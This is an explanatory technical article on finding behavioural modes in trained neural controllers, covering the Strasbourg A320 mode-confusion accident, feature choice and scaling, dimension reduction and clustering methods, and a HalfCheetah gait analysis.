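# Unsupervised discovery of behavioural modes in learned controllers

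## Modes in automation and in learned controllers

A learned controller is a neural network trained to turn what a machine senses into what the machine does next, such as how hard a robot's motors pull, how far a vehicle's wheels turn, or where a game character steps. Nobody programs it separately for each situation, but the trained network may still behave as if it had several distinct modes of operation. Unsupervised mode discovery tries to find these modes from recordings of the controller at work, without labels that mark where one ends and the next begins. People want a list of modes for much the same reason that pilots want one for an autopilot. Knowing the current mode gives them a fair chance of predicting what the machine will do, and they will probably predict wrongly if they mistake it for another. Most of the research on such mistakes comes from aviation, as does the vocabulary.

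### The crash near Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg with 96 people aboard hit a mountain 10.5 nautical miles short of the runway, killing 87 of them. The autopilot was flying the aircraft down at about 3,300 feet per minute, roughly three times the rate the approach required.

The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes how the crew may have asked for that rate without meaning to. To command a descent, the pilot dialled either a rate in hundreds of feet per minute, in the autopilot's vertical speed mode, or a slope in degrees, in its flight path angle mode. The same knob set both numbers and the same window showed them. The captain had worked out a descent angle of 3.3 degrees in the briefing before the approach, which the window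 would show as 3.3, while it would show a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as 33. The button that switched between the modes was well away from the knob, and the letters naming the active mode were a third of the size of the digits.

The investigators never established exactly what happened, but they kept three hypotheses. The captain may have forgotten to change mode, or pressed an identical button next to the knob by mistake. He may instead have meant to stay in vertical speed mode and dialled the briefed number out of habit. The third possibility, which they considered very improbable, was that a fault in the panel corrupted a correct selection. Only the first is strictly a confusion about modes, because in the second the captain was in the mode he intended but entered the wrong value. The usual account, in which the pilots mixed up the two modes, is therefore likely but unproven.

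On every hypothesis, though, the crew failed to notice the steep descent, which lasted just under a minute. Twenty-eight seconds before impact, the captain saw the airspeed building up and extended the airbrakes, which dealt with the speed but not the descent causing it. The Commission of Investigation concluded that he was probably almost totally confident that the autopilot was doing what he thought he had asked for. The window now shows a rate of descent with two more zeros, as -3300, according to *Airbus A320-111*, an accident summary by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

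Such misreadings are not rare. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) cites a study that found 184 incidents involving mode awareness in a US reporting database. It also cites an Australian survey of 1,268 pilots, 73% of whom said they had accidentally selected a wrong mode.

### What a mode is

Joshi and colleagues use the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's definition of a mode as a mutually exclusive set of system behaviours. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) defines it as a system configuration that corresponds to one behaviour or a set of them. Leveson therefore defines a mode by what the system does, whereas the FAA defines it by how the system is set up. In an autopilot the configuration and the behaviour correspond because engineers built one to produce the other, but in a trained network they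 may not.

Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, look at the system strictly from outside. They count two conditions as different modes only if the system may behave differently from then on in a way that affects safety. By that test, vertical speed and flight path angle are different modes even while the aircraft is flying level and only a few small letters tell them apart, because the same number in the window will lead to a different descent in each mode.

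Mode confusion is an operator's belief that the system is in one mode when it is in another, or that it will switch when it will not. Bredereke and Lankenau give a toy example that shows why it is hard to detect. A machine accepts the inputs a and b and outputs x, y or z after each. The user's mental model lacks one of the machine's modes. If the user enters a four times, the machine outputs x, y, z, x, as the user expects. If the user enters a, b, a, a, the machine outputs x, y, z, z, but the user expects x, y, z, x. The machine and the mental model diverge at the second input, but the user can't see the difference until the fourth output, and won't see it at all without entering b.

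Mode changes also cause trouble, particularly when they are side effects of other actions. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, discuss the 1990 crash at Bangalore, where a pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, the selection also put the autopilot into a mode that idles the engines and ignores programmed altitude limits. The crew realised this ten seconds before impact. When the same researchers had twenty airline pilots fly a simulator, some made the opposite mistake of entering a new target without activating the mode needed to reach it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond.

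Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, attribute mode confusion to inaccurate mental models. That seems too narrow for the Strasbourg accident, where the captain presumably knew that both modes existed. Bredereke and Lankenau's list of causes also includes missed signals and memory lapses, which fit the accident better.

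### A controller with no mode variable

In an autopilot, the mode is a value in memory. Engineers wrote the rules for changing it, so they can ask exact questions about it. Joshi and colleagues wanted to know every way in which a representative flight guidance system could enter its roll mode, a default that takes over when another mode drops out. They started with nineteen known ways. Using proof tools, they found two more that people familiar with the specification had missed, which gave them a complete list of twenty-one. Regulators also rely on autopilots having explicit modes. *Flight guidance system*, a US rule in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations), requires an autopilot to indicate its current mode, along with any armed modes (those waiting for a condition to come true), transitions and reversions.

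Such an indicator cannot be wired to a trained network, because no location in the network's memory stands for "descending by angle" unless the designers deliberately added a mode input. The network computes an action layer by layer, each time multiplying its inputs by stored weights, adding up the results and passing the sums through a simple non-linear function. There is also no written mode logic to consult, because training adjusted the weights until the controller performed well, and nobody decided which regimes, if any, would result. Any mode must therefore be inferred from data, and the inference can be mistaken in ways that reading a variable cannot.

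### A car in a valley

Mountain Car is a standard practice problem that is simple enough to explain in full. A car starts at the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. In the usual version with a continuous throttle, full power changes the car's velocity by 0.0015 per time step, while gravity on the steepest part of the slope changes it by 0.0025 in the opposite direction. If the car starts from rest at the bottom and drives straight up, it stalls a little under halfway. It has to climb part of the left-hand slope first and gain speed on the way down.

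The **state** here is two numbers, the car's position and its velocity. The **action** is one number that gives the direction and strength of the push. The **policy** is the rule that maps the state to the action, which in a learned controller is the trained network. A **run**, or trajectory, is the time-ordered record of states and actions from one episode, for example from a start on the valley floor until the car reaches the goal. A run of 100 time steps is a table with 100 rows and three columns.

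The network computes many intermediate numbers between the state and the action. A **hidden activation** is the vector of outputs of one inner layer at one time step. Remman and Lekkas (2024) trained a policy on Mountain Car in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*. The policy's last inner layer has 64 units, so recording their outputs widens each row from 3 numbers to 67.

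The similarly named **hidden state** is the memory vector that a recurrent network carries from one time step to the next. It lets the network respond differently to the same position and velocity, depending on what happened before. The A320's autopilot had memory in this sense, since the same digits on the same knob gave a gentle descent or a steep one depending on whether someone had pressed a button earlier. A plain network has no such memory and computes its output only from its current input, so any modes it has must be regions of its input space.

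**Clustering** sorts the rows of the table into groups, without labels, so that rows in the same group are closer together, by some measure of distance, than rows in different groups. For the car, it might return one group for backing up the left-hand slope, another for the rush across the valley floor and another for the final climb. Each group is then a candidate for a **behavioural mode**, a proposed discrete regime within which the controller responds to its situation in one consistent way. The regime is only proposed because the grouping depends on a distance measure that the analyst chose, whereas Bredereke and Lankenau could use safety to decide which differences to merge and which to keep.

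Two random seeds affect the modes found. The **analysis seed** initialises the clustering, or the embedding (a low-dimensional version of the data, for plotting or clustering) that often comes before it. With a new analysis seed, the same recordings of the same controller may fall into different groups. The **training seed** initialises the training, so a new one gives a different controller. For example, the simplest rule that solves the problem is to push at full power in whatever direction the car is already moving, with a tie-break for when the car is at rest. If the rule pushes left first, the car reaches the goal in two swings (left, right), but if it pushes right first, the car needs three (right, left, right). Controllers trained with different seeds could easily differ in this way, and a list of modes drawn up for one would not quite fit the other.

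### Three meanings of "mode"

The same one-line rule shows that "mode" is ambiguous, a problem throughout this subject. The word can mean a regularity in the behaviour of the controller and its body together, which need not have any counterpart in the controller. Anyone watching the three-swing run would divide it into two such modes, in which the car first builds up energy and then goes for the top. A clustering of the states could well separate them, because the car passes position -0.3 at a velocity of about 0.02 on the failed swing to the right and nearly 0.07 on the successful one. The rule contains no such division, since it pushes right at full power on both swings, as it does whenever the car is moving right. The swings differ in the speed that the car has picked up on the slopes.

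"Mode" can also mean a distinction inside the network. This definition can lead to the opposite error, finding modes that have no effect on behaviour. Suppose that one of the 64 units outputs 0 whenever the car is left of the valley floor and 5 whenever it is right of it, and that its weight to the action is zero. A clustering of the hidden activations might well find two clean groups, even though deleting the unit would not change any action.

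The remaining meaning is the perceived mode, a regime that a human operator distinguishes and uses to predict the system. In the most likely account of Strasbourg, the autopilot held a vertical speed setting and the aircraft descended at that speed, while the captain believed he was on a 3.3-degree slope. Operators can also perceive a mode where there is none. Someone watching the car slow down near the top of a swing may well say that it is hesitating, though the rule keeps it at full power until it turns round.

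Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Clear groups in the recorded runs do not show that the network treats those situations differently. Separate groups of hidden activations do not show that any action depends on them, or that an operator could tell them apart. If ten operators agree on a mode, their agreement is evidence only about the operators until someone checks it against the controller. Published definitions tend to blur these distinctions. Remman and Lekkas define behaviour modes as "consistent approaches or tactics" that an agent brings to particular situations. "Tactics" suggests something in the policy, while "consistent approaches" could equally describe a pattern in the motion. Readers have to check what was measured to know which claim the evidence supports.

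The analyst first records runs and chooses which columns of the table to use, then clusters the states, actions and whole trajectories, followed by the hidden activations. Clustering single rows ignores the order of events, so the next step is to fit models that divide each run into segments of time. Some of these methods look for options, which are sub-policies with their own rules for starting and stopping. These steps yield only candidate modes, so the analyst must then decide how many the data support, if any. The analyst then tests whether the same modes return with other seeds and other methods, whether altering a supposed mode inside the network changes the controller's actions, and whether the modes match the regimes that operators perceive. The safe uses of the resulting list depend on which of these tests it has passed.

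## Recording runs and choosing what to cluster

A clustering algorithm will return groups for almost any table of numbers, even one that omits important runs or uses unhelpful units. Many of the mistakes that can ruin a mode analysis therefore happen before clustering, when the analyst chooses which runs to record, which columns to keep and how much weight to give each one.

### Which runs to record

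The starting states largely determine which situations the controller encounters. Remman and Lekkas started their Mountain Car policy from 100 states on a uniform grid, with positions from -1.25 to 0.5 and velocities from -0.07 to 0.07, and let each run continue to the goal. An ordinary episode starts at rest near the valley floor, so ordinary runs would leave much of that grid empty and could never reach some of it. For instance, at position 0.3 the grid includes a car moving left at full speed. A car that starts in the valley and is moving left at 0.3 must have turned round before the goal at 0.45, and gravity and the engine together could have accelerated it to just under 0.03 at most. A mode found in that part of the grid may be real, but an operator would never see it in ordinary runs.

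Runs drawn from service have the opposite weakness, because they contain few rare events. If one run in 200 ends in failure, there is a 61% chance (0.995^100) that 100 recorded runs include no failures, and it takes about 600 runs to have a 95% chance of recording at least one. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) analysed five runs of 1,000 steps each from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 17 state variables and six motors. The controller ran well in all five, with scores that varied by only about 1%. These runs are a reasonable sample of good running, but they can't show much about what the controller does after a stumble.

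Both kinds of run are usually worth recording, along with where each row came from and how its run ended. These notes should not be used as features for clustering. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* that a sample number left among the features by mistake can stretch the data into odd, elongated shapes. A column of time steps could do the same.

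Many training methods produce a stochastic policy, which outputs the centre and spread of a bell curve and draws its action at random from that curve. Remman and Lekkas used one such method, soft actor-critic (SAC), but recorded the mean action at every step to make the runs repeatable. This removes noise from the timing of switches, but it can also change where the runs go. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) replaced trained controllers' actions with random ones for 10 steps in every 100. On a task where a four-legged robot has to get past a movable box, the share of runs that reached the goal rose from 45.8% to 68.7%. Controllers trained with an older method changed by only 0.1 percentage points on average across nine tasks. Such bursts are much cruder than a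 policy's own noise, but the results show that randomness can affect one controller a lot and another hardly at all. It is therefore safest to record whichever version will be deployed. The mean can also be an action that the controller never takes. For example, if a policy can only push fully left or fully right, and does each half the time, its mean action is zero.

### Sampling interval and windows

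A recording can only represent oscillations up to half its sampling rate. *Athena-WBC* (2026), a paper on humanoid robot control, treats action changes between 8 and 25 Hz as jitter. Ten samples per second would be too few to capture that band, and a 9 Hz tremor would appear in the data as a 1 Hz sway, which clustering might separate out as a mode. It is safer to record at every control step, then filter out the high frequencies before downsampling. Recording at every step makes neighbouring rows almost identical, so 3,000 rows from one minute of walking may hold only about 60 strides' worth of evidence.

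The unit of analysis can be a single step, a sliding window of consecutive steps or a whole run. A single step has a precise time, but it can't show a pattern that takes several steps to unfold. A whole run can show such a pattern, but it gets only one label even if it passes through four modes. Remman and Lekkas recorded whole runs because they wanted behaviour that extends over time, then used their algorithm to cut the runs into pieces.

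Window length matters because a long window is more likely to span a change of mode. In a run of 1,000 steps, a window of 50 steps that moves forward 10 at a time gives 96 rows. If the controller changes mode every 100 steps, 49% of possible window positions straddle a change and mix two modes. These mixtures resemble each other and can easily form their own group, which looks like a third mode. A window of 10 steps reduces the share to 9% but may be too short to measure a slow oscillation. A sensible length is therefore well below the shortest dwell time of interest (how long the system stays in a mode before leaving it). Since nobody knows the dwell times in advance, the analyst should try several lengths.

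### States, actions and hidden activations

Groups of states may reflect the terrain or the physics of the body more than the controller, as with the Mountain Car's two swings to the right. Groups of actions are closer to the controller's decisions but leave out the circumstances in which it made them. The one-line Mountain Car rule always pushes at full power, so clustering its actions gives two groups, left and right.

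The next state is often a useful extra column. In a deterministic simulator it adds no information, because the state and action already determine it, but it changes the distances between rows. Two rows with similar states and actions end up farther apart if one leads to a fall and the other doesn't. An ablation that adds actions and next states to the features is best run while choosing the number of modes.

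Of these signals, only hidden activations can directly show a distinction inside the network, but they are also the messiest. Remman and Lekkas found that several of their 64 units were constant or closely tracked other units. Duplicate units distort distances, since ten copies of a unit count ten times in the squared distance.

For clustering windows, a few action statistics often work better than the raw sequence. For example, three windows of ten throttle values might all have a mean of 0. The throttle stays at 0 in the first window, holds +1 for five steps and then -1 for five in the second, and alternates between +1 and -1 at every step in the third. The variance separates the first window (0) from the other two (1), and so does the share of time at the actuator limit (0% against 100%). Of these statistics, only the switching rate separates the second window, which has one change of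 direction, from the third, which has nine.

Trained controllers can produce the third pattern. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a policy that steered an aircraft along a route with no penalty for issuing instructions. The policy issued an instruction at almost every time step, averaging 113 per episode, and frequently switched between left and right.

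For actions that vary smoothly, frequency content can serve the same purpose as the switching rate. The usual tool is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into oscillations of different speeds and gives the strength of each. *Athena-WBC* divides the strength at each frequency by the total, so that large and small movements are comparable. A humanoid controller trained without smoothness penalties had a high-frequency ratio of 0.063, compared with 0.009 for a baseline. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that neural controllers do not always have a distinct peak and sometimes show activity across the whole spectrum, so the share of power in a few fixed frequency bands is a better feature than the strongest frequency alone.

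### Controllers that push to the limit

The share of time at the actuator limit deserves special attention because trained controllers for continuous actions often behave almost like switches. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues examined this in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021), using simulated tasks such as walking and balancing a pole. They replaced the usual bell-curve policy with one that could choose only the minimum or maximum of each action (bang-bang control), and it generally performed about as well under four different training algorithms. They also counted the ordinary policies' actions and found that these were often at the extremes.

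One explanation comes from control theory. Suppose that the effect of a push *a*, between -1 and 1, is proportional to its size, and that the reward doesn't penalise effort. The best action then maximises *c* × *a*, where *c* is the benefit of pushing a little harder, so any positive *c*, whether 0.01 or 100, gives *a* = 1. If the reward deducts *a*² for effort, the best push is *c*/2 up to the limit, so a *c* of 0.01 gives a push of only 0.005. Remman and Lekkas made the opposite change to Mountain Car, replacing its penalty on the square of the push with a penalty of 1 per time step, which should favour full throttle.

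Seyde and colleagues found that penalising effort can make extreme actions less common, so an analyst has to measure saturation for each controller rather than assume it. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026) found that, on a task where full power is optimal, the 95th percentile of action size under standard SAC was already about 0.97 of the limit, and that the hard part was knowing when to switch.

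When actions saturate, they pile up in the corners of the action space. HalfCheetah has six motors, and if each is at one limit or the other, they can form 64 combinations, so clustering its raw actions could return dozens of clean groups that are only patterns of plus and minus signs. Also, if nearly every window is at the limit nearly all the time, the fraction of time spent there can't distinguish the windows, and the clustering has to rely on the timing of switches. Where saturation varies, it can be very informative. Seyde and colleagues found that the ordinary policy for swinging up and balancing a pole had two phases, with full pushes during the swing and almost none while balancing.

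### Scaling the features

Most clustering methods compare rows by Euclidean distance, which squares the difference in each column, adds up the squares and takes the root. The result depends on the units. Consider three rows from a walking robot, with its position along a corridor in metres and the tilt of its body in radians:

| Row | Position (m) | Tilt (rad) | Distance from A, unscaled | Distance from A, scaled |
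|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, upright | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, toppling | 4.1 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 6.0 |
| C, upright | 6.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.67 |

Without scaling, the upright robot at A is closer to the toppling one at B than to the upright one at C, because a 2 m difference in position adds more to the distance than a 34-degree (about 0.6 rad) difference in tilt. If position were measured in millimetres, A and C would be 2,000 apart and tilt would have almost no effect. The last column uses z-scores, which subtract each column's mean and divide by its standard deviation (here 3 m and 0.1 rad). With z-scores, the two upright robots, A and C, are the closest pair.

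The Mountain Car swings from the previous section have the same problem. At position -0.3, the failed and successful swings differ in velocity by 0.05, which is over a third of the velocity range. Unscaled clustering gives this difference the same weight as a difference of 0.05 in position, which is only about 3% of the track.

Z-scores are a reasonable default, but they give every column equal weight. A nearly constant hidden unit that varies by 0.001 ends up with the same spread as one that swings between 0 and 5, so such units should be removed before scaling. If position along the corridor is irrelevant to the robot's gait, dropping that column is better than scaling it. The means and standard deviations should be computed from all the runs together, because scaling each run separately would erase differences between them. The same values should then be used to scale any runs recorded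 later.

### How dimension reduction works

A table of hidden activations may have hundreds of columns. Distances between rows tend to become nearly equal in so many dimensions, which makes it hard to tell close rows from distant ones. Dimension reduction replaces the columns with fewer columns that preserve some chosen property of the data.

**PCA** (principal component analysis) finds perpendicular directions in the data, ordered by variance, and keeps the first few. It computes them from the covariances of the centred columns. Suppose a hip angle and a knee angle, both z-scored, have a correlation of 0.8. The first component is their sum (suitably scaled), with a variance of 1.8, and the second is their difference, with a variance of 0.2. Keeping only the first preserves 90% of the variance. But if two gaits differ in whether the knee leads the hip, the difference may lie entirely in the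 discarded 10%. PCA can merge groups in this way, but it can't move neighbouring points farther apart, because a projection never increases distances.

**t-SNE** is designed to keep neighbours close together. For each row, it converts the distances to all other rows into probabilities using a bell curve, so close rows get high values and distant ones get almost none. It sets the width of each curve so that every row has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called perplexity. It then places the rows on a plane, usually at random, computes similar probabilities there using a curve that falls off more slowly, and moves the points until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible. The penalty is large if neighbours end up far apart. Distances between well-separated groups on the map mean very little.

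**UMAP** starts by linking each row to its *k* nearest neighbours. The closest neighbour gets a link of full strength, however far away it is, and the others get weaker ones. If row A links to B with a weight of 0.8 and B to A with 0.5, UMAP combines the weights as 0.8 + 0.5 - 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. Linked points then attract each other on the map, while randomly chosen unlinked points repel each other. The attraction is stronger than in t-SNE, so the groups look tighter. Yasui and colleagues used 15 neighbours. In a run recorded at 50 steps per second, a row's 15 neighbours could all come from the same third of a second, and each run may then become a separate thread on the map.

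**PaCMAP** adds some longer-range structure. *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, which uses pairs of near neighbours, "mid-near" pairs, and pairs of distant points that it pushes apart. To find a mid-near partner for a row, it samples six others and takes the second closest. It starts from a PCA layout, and the weight on mid-near pairs falls from 1,000 to 3 over the first 100 rounds and to 0 after 200, so the broad arrangement settles before the local detail. On a three-dimensional scan of a mammoth skeleton, t-SNE broke the animal into spurious clusters, while PaCMAP kept its overall shape and its toes. The comparison comes from PaCMAP's inventors, though the figures are fairly convincing.

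### How the maps create and split groups

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that a t-SNE map can't show how separate the groups were in the original data. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies all of a row's bell-curve values by the same factor, which cancels when t-SNE converts them to probabilities. For example, if rows are 1 apart within groups and 3 apart between them, the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 1,000 to both changes the distances to 31.64 and 31.76. The groups are now barely separated, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same map. Something similar can happen in practice, because independent noise in many columns adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance.

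Bergam and colleagues also found that t-SNE often places outliers inside ordinary groups. This is a problem for mode discovery because a rare event, such as the only recorded crash, may be grouped with normal driving.

t-SNE and UMAP can also split data that belong together. In *TopoMap* (2020), t-SNE scattered points that formed one connected group in the original data across several parts of the map. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) clustered a hidden layer of a neural radio receiver and got 139 groups without UMAP and 1,176 with it. The smaller set was easier to relate to signal quality, and the paper suggests that UMAP had split continuous data. De Bodt and colleagues found that UMAP and especially t-SNE emphasised separate clusters in data from developing brain tissue and did not show the continuous change with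 age. A controller's runs are also largely continuous, since a body moves smoothly from one posture to the next.

The best-known measurements of distortion come from cell biology. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after reduction to two dimensions. The average Jaccard distance (0 for identical sets, 1 for sets with nothing in common) was consistently above 0.7, which corresponds to keeping fewer than 14 of the 30 neighbours. The reduction also poorly preserved the ranking of which cell types were closest to each other, with correlations of 0.4 or less.

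Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* that this misses what the maps are good at. They also found that the maps kept fewer than 40% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours, but a cell's neighbours on the map were of its own type more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% for two-dimensional PCA. Most of their type labels came from earlier clustering, which might favour methods that draw clusters, but simulated data with known types led to the same conclusion. This seems a fair defence of the maps as pictures, but it does not extend to clustering on them, and both sides advise against using two-dimensional maps for quantitative analysis.

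### Whether to cluster before or after reducing

*Assessing the impact of dimensionality reduction on clustering performance* (Amate, Lounissi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reducing the number of dimensions improves clustering, using 1,165 synthetic and 20 real datasets with known groups, all z-scored. On the real data, which had 3 to 166 columns, reduction did not significantly improve k-means, which assigns each row to the nearest of *k* centres. It made Gaussian mixtures, which fit overlapping bell-shaped clouds, worse on average. Hierarchical clustering, which merges rows step by step, benefited from a nonlinear version of PCA, which gave better results on up to 80% of the datasets. The study left out t-SNE and UMAP because their results vary with the random seed and settings.

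The strongest evidence for UMAP comes from much wider tables. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (2024) clustered image-network outputs that had 768 or 2,048 columns. UMAP mostly beat both PCA and no reduction, though one network did better with PCA.

A workable rule follows from this:

- With up to a few dozen scaled columns, which covers most states and action statistics, cluster first and use a two-dimensional map only to display the result.
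- With hundreds of hidden units, remove the constant ones, reduce with PCA and cluster the components.
- Use UMAP or PaCMAP before clustering only as a second analysis, in perhaps 5 to 10 dimensions, and trust a group more if it also appears without them. De Bodt and colleagues regard even this as needing more validation.

Yasui and colleagues broke the first part of the rule by using UMAP to reduce 17 state variables to two before clustering. They were concerned that distances in the original space might be unreliable, but 17 variables is well within the range where Amate and colleagues found that clustering without reduction usually works. The phases Yasui and colleagues found may still be right, and repeating the clustering on the 17 scaled variables would be a quick check.

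Remman and Lekkas were more cautious about the number of dimensions. They used PaCMAP to reduce their 64 units to 13 dimensions, because 13 principal components explained 99.9% of the variance. However, they chose PaCMAP's neighbour setting by comparing two-dimensional maps and picking the one that separated the data most clearly while keeping the runs intact, so clear separation is weak evidence of modes. Using PaCMAP also raised the number of clusters from 17 to 42.

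## Clustering states, actions and whole trajectories

Once the table of recordings is ready, the analyst chooses a clustering algorithm. Each algorithm finds groups of certain shapes easily and tends to split or merge groups of other shapes, so the candidate modes depend partly on the algorithm.

### Three algorithms and the shapes they find

**k-means** requires the number of clusters, *k*, in advance. It places *k* centres, often on randomly chosen rows, and assigns every row to its nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the mean of its rows and repeats both steps until the centres stop moving. This reduces the sum of squared distances between rows and their centres, which favours round groups of similar width. According to *Clustering*, the guide in the documentation for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, k-means works poorly on elongated groups. Such groups are common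 in recorded runs because a smooth movement traces a curve through the state space.

**Ward's method** starts with every row as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the same sum of squares. Merging clusters of *m* and *n* rows whose centres are a distance *d* apart adds *mn*/(*m* + *n*) × *d*². The mergers form a tree, which the analyst cuts at the desired number of clusters. Ward's method also tends to produce compact groups of similar size. Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, found that common software packages implement it differently, so an analysis should name the package it used.

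**DBSCAN** takes a radius and a minimum number of rows instead of a number of clusters. A row is a core row if at least that many rows lie within the radius of it. DBSCAN puts core rows within the radius of each other in the same cluster, adds any other rows within the radius of a core row, and marks the rest as noise. Its clusters can have any shape, but the same density threshold applies everywhere.

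The differences show up even on a line. *Robust Hierarchical Clustering* gives an example of three groups of unequal size, which can be written with 60 rows: 40 at position 0 (group A), 10 at position 5 (group B) and 10 at position 11 (group C). *Robust Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) uses it to show how Ward's method can fail. B is closer to A than to C, but merging A and B adds 40 × 10/50 × 5² = 200 to the sum of squares, while merging B and C adds only 10 × 10/20 × 6² = 180. Ward's method therefore merges B and C. The other two algorithms can give either answer, depending on how the analyst sets them up:

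| Algorithm and settings | Result |
|---|---|
| Ward's method, cut at two clusters | A; B and C together |
| k-means, *k* = 2, first centres in A and B | A; B and C together |
| k-means, *k* = 2, first centres in A and C | A and B together; C |
| DBSCAN, radius 5.5, minimum 5 rows | A and B together; C |
| DBSCAN, radius 2, minimum 5 rows | A; B; C |
| DBSCAN, radius 2, minimum 15 rows | A; B and C marked as noise |

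If A is normal driving and B and C are two rare manoeuvres, an analyst could easily conclude that there is only one rare manoeuvre, or none. The usual advice for k-means is to run it from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest sum of squares, but here that result also merges B and C (180 against 200).

Fixing the starting point doesn't always make k-means repeatable. In *A K-Means, Ward and DBSCAN repeatability study*, Bertrand, Mephu Nguifo and colleagues (2025) got inconsistent results from scikit-learn's k-means when it ran on more than two threads.

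DBSCAN can merge separate modes in recorded runs because consecutive rows are usually close together. If the rows between two modes are dense enough, they connect the modes into a single cluster.

None of the three algorithms treats actions differently from states. If HalfCheetah's 17 state variables and six motor commands are all z-scored, the actions account for 26% (6/23) of the average squared distance between rows. Multiplying the action columns by 1.68, the square root of 17/6, would give them the same total weight as the states. Even then, the algorithms would group rows by their states and actions, not by the rule the controller uses to map states to actions.

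### Ten clusters in a running robot

Yasui and colleagues applied Ward's method to their UMAP map of HalfCheetah's 5,000 recorded states, which did not include the actions. To decide where to cut the tree, they compared every number of clusters from 2 to 20 and chose ten, which gave the lowest **transition entropy**. This measures how uncertain the next recorded state's cluster is when the current one's is known.

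For a single cluster, the transition entropy is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where each *p* is the share of its transitions that go to a particular cluster (including itself). The overall entropy is the average over clusters, weighted by number of rows. Cluster 5, for example, has 545 transitions: 276 to cluster 0, 22 to cluster 1, 1 to cluster 2, 2 back to itself and 244 to cluster 6. The shares are 0.506, 0.040, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.448, which give an entropy of about 0.87 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). An even split between two clusters would give 0.69, and the few other transitions add the rest. Cluster 7 has 250 transitions to cluster 8 and only 1 elsewhere, so its entropy is about 0.03.

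The following table lists the entropy and dwell time for each of the ten clusters, calculated from the published counts. The last column shows how well a simple model fitted the controller's actions in each cluster.

| Cluster | Posture | Rows | Most common next cluster | Entropy (nats) | Mean dwell (steps) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | In the air, limbs extended | 764 | 1 (74%) | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.76 |
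| 1 | Front leg lands | 622 | 2 (98%) | 0.11 | 1.01 | 0.61 |
| 2 | Rear leg pulls in | 645 | 3 (95%) | 0.26 | 1.03 | 0.70 |
| 3 | Rear leg pulls in further | 621 | 4 (98%) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 4 | Leans back | 615 | 5 (87%) | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 5 | Rises into the air | 546 | 0 (51%) | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 6 | In the air, leaning back | 260 | 7 (79%) | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 7 | Rear leg or both legs land | 251 | 8 (100%) | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
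| 8 | Jumps again | 324 | 9 (92%) | 0.28 | 1.08 | 0.85 |
| 9 | In the air | 352 | 0 (76%) | 0.71 | 1.18 | 0.82 |

Yasui and colleagues found two main cycles in these transitions. In the shorter one, the robot passes through clusters 0 to 5 in order and returns to 0. In the longer one, it continues from cluster 5 through 6, 7, 8 and 9 before returning to 0, which adds a second landing and jump. They describe the extra clusters as what happens when the robot fails to get from cluster 5 back to 0. But the longer cycle looks more like an ordinary part of the robot's gait, because 45% of transitions from cluster 5 go to 6 and the controller ran well throughout.

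The two cycles are also not completely regular. The robot sometimes stays in cluster 0 for another step or jumps ahead to cluster 6 or 7, so cluster 0 has almost as high an entropy as cluster 5. If each transition depends only on the current cluster, about 75% of departures from cluster 0 pass through clusters 1 to 5 in order. The weighted average entropy is 0.42 nats, compared with a maximum of 2.30 if all ten clusters were equally likely to come next.

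### Modes that last a twentieth of a second

A cluster's mean dwell time, in steps, is 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of its transitions that stay in the cluster. Cluster 0 has the longest, 1.22 steps, because 137 of its 763 transitions (18%) stay there. A control step of the simulated robot lasts 0.05 seconds, according to Gymnasium's documentation page *Half Cheetah*, so the mean dwell times are all between 0.05 and about 0.06 seconds. Across all clusters, 95% of transitions lead to a different cluster.

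These regimes are very short, since the controller usually makes only one decision in each. Their order is regular, but low transition entropy is weaker evidence of modes than it may seem, because it shows only that the motion repeats. For example, if an analyst recorded a clock's second hand at each one-second tick and sorted the positions into 60 clusters, the transition entropy would be zero and every dwell time would be one step, although the clock has only one way of operating.

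The gaps between the clusters could come from the recording rate. The shorter cycle takes about 6.3 control steps, or 0.31 seconds, so the recording contains only about six points per stride. If a stride takes close to a whole number of steps, these points fall in nearly the same places each time and form tight groups, even if the motion between them is smooth. The simulator divides each control step into five smaller steps of 0.01 seconds, and recording the postures at those steps would show whether the gaps fill in.

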